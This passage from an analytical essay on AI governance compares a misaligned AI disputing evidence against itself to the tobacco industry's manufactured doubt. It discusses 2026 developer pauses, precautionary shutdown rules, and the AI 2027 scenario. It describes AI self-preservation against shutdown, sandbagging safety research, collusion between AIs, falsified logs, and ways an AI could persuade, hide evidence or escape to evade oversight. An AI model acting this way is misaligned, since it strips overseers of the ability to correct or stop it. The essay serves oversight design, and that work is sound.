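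Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is the first kind of rule, and requiring a nutrition label is the second. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone rules of the first kind. But it is a reason to adopt the second kind sooner, because those rules produce information. They list fifteen rules of the second kind, including registration, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reports.

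This also addresses a problem familiar from the tobacco archives. Lawyers advise companies not to write down their products' dangers, since an opponent might use the documents in court. A careful company may therefore have few such records unless the law requires them.

Hiscott (2025) makes a similar argument in *Smokescreen* and adds that voluntary promises are not enough because big technology companies have broken them before. She also mentions reports that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned model to a public ranking while releasing a different one.

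The 2025 California report brings the two camps closer together. Although Bommasani was one of its lead writers, it treats observed harm as only one kind of evidence, alongside modelling, adversarial testing and experience with other technologies. It argues that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would do great damage. Much like Casper and colleagues, it recommends outside assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

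The two sides largely agree about gathering evidence but disagree mostly about what to do before it arrives. An order to stop an AI is a severe restriction, so on Casper and colleagues' reasoning, uncertainty could be a legitimate argument against it. The closest item on their list is a requirement that developers document whether they have procedures for shutting their systems down. When they compared six countries and the European Union in February 2025, only the EU had even a partial requirement of this kind, though Brazil was considering one. A documented procedure would save time once somebody had decided to use it, but it doesn't specify when to use it.

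### The pauses of 2026

A developer can pause some work on an AI before experts agree that it is dangerous, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. On 7 August the company announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of test results and expert assessments. It paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, without waiting to prove that the model was Critical or for outside experts to agree.

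Eleven days later OpenAI went further. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. It was also delaying its largest planned training run until it had, among other things, "more evidence of alignment". This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue, and what they had to prove was partly about misalignment. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety.

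Anthropic also acted, reporting in a post at the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

These pauses are good evidence that a developer can act on a suspicion, but weaker evidence about withholding parties in general. Each company was pausing its own work, so it needed nobody else's agreement, and both had just seen real break-ins that they could not deny. The pauses were also short and partial, unlike a permanent shutdown of a product that thousands of businesses use. OpenAI let some Astra training continue, resumed the large run on 28 August, and began releasing Astra in early September with its strongest hacking abilities restricted.

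The companies' conduct also matches their written promises only loosely. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's abilities outran the company's ability to control them. It rolled this commitment back in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic worried that a careful developer might stop while less careful ones carried on. Six months later it paused some work anyway. OpenAI had promised to halt development at the Critical level, but it applied that promise selectively and announced that it would rewrite the framework.

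*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the reason for the rewrite: OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Rules tied to a capability threshold don't take effect if nobody thinks the model is near that threshold.

### Committing in advance

A pre-commitment is a decision made in advance about what evidence will lead to what action. It would keep a party that disputes the evidence from inventing a new standard after seeing the result. But a company that writes its own rule can also rewrite it, and will be most tempted to do so when the rule becomes a burden. Anthropic's change of policy suggests that competition increases this temptation. As in the global game, a company may be willing to stop only if it expects others to stop too.

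In September 2026, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought laboratories might need to slow down as monitoring became less reliable. On 22 November, Pachocki then proposed that developers agree not to build models beyond a certain level until they could monitor them better.

He wants to define the level partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives his figures for log-perplexity on OpenAI's own code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model that began solving open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct next piece rose from about 37% to 40%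 and then 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative" abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. A drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would be as large as the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

A limit based on perplexity would avoid the trouble METR had, because nobody has to decide whether a prediction was cheating. It would also apply without proof that a model was misaligned, so disputing that proof would not lift it. But Pachocki concedes that developers use different data, that perplexity does not translate directly into ability at particular tasks, and that letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without changing its perplexity. The argument would probably move to whether monitoring had improved enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning, and people could disagree about whether a new method qualified.

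On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the proposal. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. They also argued for common standards by citing the competitive disadvantage of pausing training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models in September. When Pachocki published his essay, The Vanguard USA found no sign that any other developer had agreed.

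### Stopping unless the danger is ruled out

OpenAI already uses a precautionary trigger internally. Its monitoring system alerts staff to likely breaches of important security boundaries. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is almost the opposite of Kehoe's rule for leaded petrol, because uncertainty is a reason to pause.

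Such a rule could have defeated the campaign at the cloud company, which prevented a shutdown by lowering the company's estimate of the danger to 8%, below the 10% threshold. If the company had also agreed to suspend the AI temporarily unless the estimate was below 5%, an estimate of 8% would still have led to a suspension. By the company's usual calculation, this rule makes sense if a suspension does no more than a twentieth of the damage it might prevent.

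The drawback is false alarms. If the company suspended 100 AIs that each had an 8% chance of being misaligned, only about eight would actually be misaligned. That may be tolerable for a two-week suspension, but hardly for a permanent one. Frequent false alarms would also tempt staff to clear alarms too quickly. And at OpenAI, other AI systems examine most of the evidence before a person sees it, so the rule depends on how reliably those systems assess it.

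A temporary suspension needs a way to end, and independent investigators could help most with that. They would have to be more independent than METR was in June, when OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR changed none of its conclusions as a result of the review, but warned readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

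Aviation offers a better model. American accident investigators can demand records but can't ground an aircraft, because that is the regulator's job. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and European regulators grounded it on 12 March. American regulators still said on 12 March that they had no basis for grounding it, but did so the next day. Ethiopia's final report on the crash came out in December 2022. Each regulator had therefore acted for its own airspace on early and disputed evidence. Airlines could at least fly other aircraft while the 737 MAX was grounded.

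A similar rule for AI might restrict a model after a serious incident and keep the restriction in place until investigators reported. Anyone who prolonged the dispute would also prolong the restriction. The investigators would need a legal right to the developer's records. Otherwise, the developer could prevent them from reaching a conclusion by withholding the records, then complain that the restriction had no end.

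## How far an AI resembles a company defending its product

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, blogger Scott Alexander and several others, contains the most detailed imagined case of people deciding whether to stop a suspect AI. In September 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI researcher that thinks about fifty times as fast as a person. Training rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks and for seeming honest, so it cares about research success and treats its developers' rules as an annoyance. It plans to build a successor, Agent-5, that will serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. No rule determines whether to stop Agent-4, and a committee votes six to four on the question.

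An older model notices that Agent-4 does some safety research better when random noise disturbs its thinking, as if it had been using some of its intelligence to do the work badly. Probes of its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to do so. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, but together they alarm the safety team, and a whistleblower leaks the team's memo. The government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Executives and less worried researchers reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The chief executive suggests extra training and monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

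The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. Quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which makes sure the committee sees reassuring evidence and nothing that would make it stop. In 2030 a later AI that inherited Agent-5's aims kills almost everyone. In the other, the committee votes six to four to slow down. OpenBrain locks the copies' shared memory, brings in several dozen outside researchers, and asks isolated copies the same questions. The copies contradict one another, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and returns to older models.

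Doubt is most useful when a committee is already evenly split. In a committee of ten, two members changing sides is enough to reverse a 6–4 vote. Suppose each member independently has a 60% chance of voting to slow down. At least six will do so about 63% of the time. If a campaign lowers each member's chance to 50%, that falls to about 38%.

But the scenario does not show Agent-4 influencing the vote. People argue for continuing, and Agent-5 begins to manage the committee only after the vote. The scenario describes this as fairly easy by then, because the committee has already decided that things are probably fine and nothing bad has happened since.

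### Would Agent-4 give up so easily?

*AI 2027* is meant as a prediction and recommends neither of its endings. According to the scenario, it is very plausible that nobody would catch a misaligned AI at all. The AI would also be unlikely to try to escape from its data centre, because people would probably notice eventually and it could gain more by staying trusted.

One reader asked why Agent-4, which ran OpenBrain's network security and could have noticed suspicion of it growing, let people lock its memory. One of the writers called this the best objection so far and replied that Agent-4 might be much better at research than at office politics, and that the committee might act before Agent-4 found out.

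In the AI Futures Project's sequel, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Agent-4 resists. The American government orders Agent-4 and a rival company's AI, Elara-3, to test each other. Agent-4 casts suspicion on Elara-3, and human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, because it is "more likely than not" to be misaligned. By then China has a stolen copy, and other copies soon spread abroad. More than a dozen governments start using Agent-4, which tells them that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. In his comments on the sequel, Kokotajlo admits that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" in the original slowdown ending.

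The United States and China both give up Agent-4, and both have another powerful AI. Most of the governments that keep it have no comparable AI of their own. As with CFCs, parties with a substitute can act on weaker evidence. One reader thought the sequel overrated everyone, and predicted that evidence of misalignment would make headlines for a day and then disappear.

Neither story is evidence that any of this will happen. The writers chose each event, and although Kokotajlo supports the sequel by citing exercises in which people act out such crises, those exercises depend on what the players think AI can do. The stories are useful because they specify who would have to doubt the evidence, and when. The target in the first story is one or two undecided members of a single committee, and the AI needs many governments to disagree only in the sequel.

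### Money, allies and credibility

Tobacco companies could pay for a research committee and for advertisements in 448 newspapers. An AI has no legal right to own money, so it would have to persuade people to spend theirs or steal some, and payments leave records. This puts it in a worse financial position than any company, but it would also need less money because it could write critiques itself in minutes. By contrast, *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) describes how the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, offered $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the United Nations' climate assessment.

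Like a company defending its product, the AI would need respected people to endorse its critique of the evidence, though it might not have to pay them. *AI 2027* points out that the science of alignment is so young that someone has usually been willing to call almost any approach safe, especially if they came up with it. The AI could find such people and pass on what they had already written.

An AI may have more human allies than a cigarette maker did, because its users can include the officials who would have to restrict it. In the race ending, senior officials talk to Agent-5 for hours a day and would miss it as they would a friend. But most people who rely on an AI would be content with a safer model that did the job as well, and its developer might prefer one too. A cigarette company, by contrast, could not replace cigarettes with something harmless and keep its business, so its shareholders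 had reason to defend the product to the end.

An AI defending itself has less credibility than the cigarette makers had in 1954, because many people still thought of them as respectable businesses, whereas people already know that a misaligned AI might lie. Investigators can also question an AI for as long as they like, while a company can send a lawyer to answer for it. In the AI 2027 scenario, when OpenBrain's staff ask Agent-4 about its research, it tells them the work is too complicated for people to understand. In the scenario's slowdown ending, the outside experts become suspicious and ask for details. However, an official who reads an AI's summary of test results may not notice that the AI has an interest in them. Experiments suggest that people discount an argument more when they know what its source is trying to achieve, so an AI would be better placed than a company wherever its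 interest went unnoticed.

### Copies, rivals and records

The cigarette makers had to keep one another in line. Liggett stayed out of the joint campaign, and a law firm employee stole some of the most damaging papers. *AI 2027* assumes that copies of an AI would stay united much more easily. Individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, since that happens constantly in ordinary research, but the collective tries to preserve itself. If real AIs behave like this, no copy has a reason to defect, and an AI could keep up a joint campaign much more easily than an industry could.

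The evidence from 2026 is mixed. None of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face is known to have reported the others, but at least one refused to take part. When AI judges misreported refusals, they showed no sign of being more lenient toward their own refusals than toward other models'. Copies of a model can cooperate because they share a task or a principle, even if they don't care whether the model survives.

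An AI is worse placed than a company to run a long campaign unless it can give its successors suitable aims. Philip Morris was the same company in 1998 as in 1954, whereas OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. A campaign lasting years would have to pass through many models, and each would need to share the earlier models' aims or have another reason to defend them. In AI 2027, Agent-4 has to work out how to give Agent-5 suitable aims, which is the same problem Agent-4's developers failed to solve.

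Rival AIs could rebut the accused AI's claims. No large cigarette maker gained by proving that cigarettes were deadly, but an AI developer might gain from exposing a competitor's model. According to the sequel, the honest AI has an advantage in such a contest because false stories eventually have holes, but the misaligned AI has advantages too, because it can break laws and act without permission. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* makes a related point about oversight. Better AI helps people build monitors but also helps misaligned systems evade them, so the outcome depends on whether monitoring or evasion improves faster.

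A rival AI is useful only if officials can tell which AI to believe. In the sequel, officials face two AIs that accuse each other, and the less honest one is more capable. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to support each other against people. An accused AI is therefore in a weaker position than a tobacco company if at least one capable rival is trustworthy and people can check that rival's findings, but not if all the capable AIs are misaligned.

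An AI is at a clear disadvantage to a company at present because its developer can read its logs and written reasoning the same day, whereas tobacco documents mostly came out decades after executives wrote them. The developer can also restore an earlier version of the AI and question it again, which no court could do with a company. In the fictional scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain compares the answers of copies of Agent-4 frozen one week ago, two weeks ago and so on.

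This disadvantage may not last. The Hugging Face logs were incomplete, and agents had falsified some of them. By 2027 in the scenario, the most advanced models think in a form that even older AIs can't read. An AI whose reasoning nobody can follow would be better placed than the tobacco companies with their internal papers, because records of its reasoning would never come out in a form anyone could use.

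### Weeks instead of decades

At OpenBrain, Agent-4 does a year of work every week. At that rate, an AI could do fourteen years of thinking, the time between Doll and Hill's study and the Surgeon General's report, in fourteen weeks. A delay that seems short to a committee might be long enough for the AI to finish a successor or make itself harder to remove. The effects of AI persuasion fade within months, but that would also matter less at this speed.

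But an AI that thinks fifty times as fast as a person can't build power stations fifty times as fast. If it has to keep people in doubt until it no longer needs them, the dispute could last years even under Cotra's forecast. Speed also helps the people testing and running the AI. Lung cancer took decades to appear in smokers, while testers can repeat an experiment on an AI within days and an operator can switch off a server in minutes.

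Most of the AI's advantages are therefore in short, private disputes, where it can reach the people deciding and they have little time to check its claims. The tobacco industry's campaign was long and public, and an AI would find such a campaign harder because it would have to survive repeated tests, hostile rivals and its own replacement.

### People may dispute the evidence themselves

Developers, investors and users may not need an AI's help to dispute the evidence against it. In *AI 2027*, the people who call the evidence inconclusive have money, careers or national security at stake. In the race ending, their side wins the vote, and Agent-4 goes on deceiving OpenBrain more cautiously. The critics of the 2026 incident reports also needed no encouragement from an AI.

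This objection is serious. If people would have caused the whole delay anyway, the AI did not cause it, and the tobacco comparison fits the developer much better than its product. Anyone looking for a secret campaign by the AI might then miss an ordinary commercial campaign by the developer. The remedies would be familiar, such as independent testers and rules on conflicts of interest.

An AI could still make the difference in a close case. Suppose the cloud company's threshold for shutting the AI down is a 10% chance of misalignment, and the developer's objections have lowered its estimate from 15% to 11%. If the AI's own arguments lower the estimate to 9%, the company will leave it running. The AI's arguments would also matter if its developer stopped disputing the evidence. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a developer can decide to stop some work despite the cost. A misaligned AI would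 then lose its most useful ally, and would have to persuade the developer again or appeal directly to customers and governments.

Investigators might find it very hard to separate the influence of a company's executives from that of its AI. An executive who asks an AI for the best arguments against a troubling report will get them from any competent model, misaligned or not. The executive's motive would be real, but the AI might also have contributed to the dispute.

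### Easier ways to survive

An AI that could run a manufactured-doubt campaign might prefer to hide the evidence, make itself indispensable or copy itself elsewhere. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 mostly keeps bad evidence from appearing, so there is little to dispute. An AI that can do this would manufacture doubt only as a fallback.

Arguing, however, reveals little about whether an AI is misaligned, because an aligned AI would also dispute evidence against it. Being caught trying to escape would be strong evidence of misalignment. A cautious misaligned AI might therefore choose to argue even if escape looked possible.

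The conjecture best fits an AI that persuades well but can't reliably hide or escape, which seems a realistic combination. In 2026, AI models out-persuaded champion debaters in text conversations, yet Hugging Face locked out hundreds of agents once it had found them. How long this combination will last is unknown. If AI systems learn to conceal their conduct soon after they learn to persuade officials, casting doubt on the evidence could be their best option for only a short time.

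The AI also has the difficulty that one party may be able to stop it alone, as OpenBrain's leaders could have done before the committee existed. The mathematics of joint action hardly matters until copies of the AI have spread, as they do in the sequel. This is probably the best reason to keep a suspect model in few places while people examine it.

### If the accused AI is right

Elara-3, which is honest, also has to defend itself against an accusation in the sequel. A rule that officials should ignore whatever an accused AI says would have made them ignore Elara-3 as well as Agent-4. Real tests are often flawed, and the model being tested may know better than anyone why it behaved as it did.

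Both kinds of AI would object, so an objection alone reveals very little, though its content may reveal more. Suppose the cloud company estimates a 15% chance that the AI is misaligned, and that independent experts will confirm a serious flaw in the test 60% of the time if the alarm is false but only 20% of the time if the AI is misaligned. If they confirm one, the company's estimate should fall to about 6%, and it would be right to keep the servers on. But if the AI can find a flaw that experts confirm 90% of the time whether or not it is misaligned, the estimate should stay at 15%.

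Nearly every test has small flaws, and a capable AI will find them. Testers should ask whether a flaw could have changed the result, then correct it and run the test again. This helps an innocent AI, but it also gives a misaligned one some time unless testers keep it restricted in the meantime. The second test can still mislead if the AI behaves well because it recognises the test, so a clean result should not automatically cancel the first one.

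### Telling honest doubt from manufactured doubt

Motive is a poor way to distinguish the two. Biddle and Leuschner consider why the think tank's $10,000 offer seems wrong. It rewarded a particular conclusion, but scientists often set out to confirm what they expect. It served a political and economic purpose, but the desire for money or fame can also lead researchers to try useful ideas that others have neglected. Doubt from people who don't care about the truth is probably harmful, but many climate sceptics are sincere, and outsiders can rarely prove that somebody isn't. Judging an AI's sincerity would be harder still, because it might not know that it was misaligned.

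Biddle and Leuschner therefore look at what dissent does. They use the idea of inductive risk, which is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In their account, dissent harms the growth of knowledge if it meets all four of these conditions:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
- The dissenting research breaks established standards.
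- It avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
- Those two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

Their example of a broken standard is research on bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles the hormone oestrogen. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses linked it to harm, but no industry-funded study did. Some industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, although toxicologists expect researchers to choose animals that respond to the kind of substance they are testing.

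If the hypothesis is that an AI is misaligned, wrongly rejecting it could be disastrous, so the first condition holds for sincere and insincere critics alike. A critic who demands very strong proof before a shutdown will often meet the third condition too. The fourth fits less neatly, because a catastrophe would also hurt the developer, though the developer keeps most of the profit from carrying on. That leaves mainly the second condition to separate good objections from bad ones, but AI testing has few standards as settled as the toxicologists' rule about rats.

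de Melo-Martín and Intemann, in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), argue that the usual criteria for bad dissent are flawed and that attempts to target it can make matters worse. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, reports two of their objections. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS threaten drug companies' profits, so their dissent does not protect producers, but it is harmful all the same. And the two sides may disagree about whether anyone broke a standard, because one group's signal is another group's noise. The first example does not refute Biddle and Leuschner, who never claimed to cover every case. The second is a real problem for AI, where testers and developers already disagree about how to count cheating.

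Miller proposes that dissent is inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, distributes the risks of error unjustly, or sets the standard of evidence outside a workable range. He gives the example of an industry researcher who fed genetically modified maize to ladybirds. Almost all died after eight days. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and called the maize safe. A developer that ended each test of an AI just before misconduct usually began would be doing the same thing.

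The condition about unjust risks would not have settled the argument at OpenBrain. One side thinks continuing imposes an unfair risk on everybody, and the other thinks slowing down imposes one by letting China win. In such cases, Miller recommends relying on the view more likely to be based on knowledge. That works for HIV, where one view has overwhelming scientific support, but it helps less with AI, where experts disagree.

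*On Epistemically Detrimental Dissent* (2022) argues that the core of the problem is skewed science combined with effective public dissemination, and that neither hidden agendas nor severe consequences are essential to it. With an AI, dissemination may be easier to regulate than skewed science. A committee could let an accused AI submit one signed rebuttal that every member and outside expert can read, but forbid it to lobby members separately. They would still see any sound argument the AI made, and the AI could not tell each member something different.

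Limiting the number of objections the AI can raise would also help. Paetkau (2024), in *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, notes that harmful dissent takes up resources that scientists could better use for discovery. If an AI can write a plausible objection in a minute and a tester needs a day to answer it, the tester will need twelve working weeks to answer an hour of the AI's objections. The committee could ask for the three objections most likely to change the result and answer those first.

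Judging critics by their style is riskier. *Public Debate, Scientific Skepticism, and Science Denial* (2017) argues that denial takes similar forms whatever the subject, and often includes talk of conspiracies. These patterns may help identify human campaigns, but a capable AI could easily avoid such talk. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, it is the people who correctly suspect Agent-5 of trickery who sound like conspiracy theorists.

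A fairer test is to ask critics beforehand what result would change their minds. A sincere critic can often answer, and loses nothing by answering. The tobacco companies never named such a result. Someone who would reject every possible result has set the standard outside Miller's workable range. The committee would have to ask the AI's accusers the same question. If no test could reassure them either, they might still be right about the AI, but more testing would not end the dispute.
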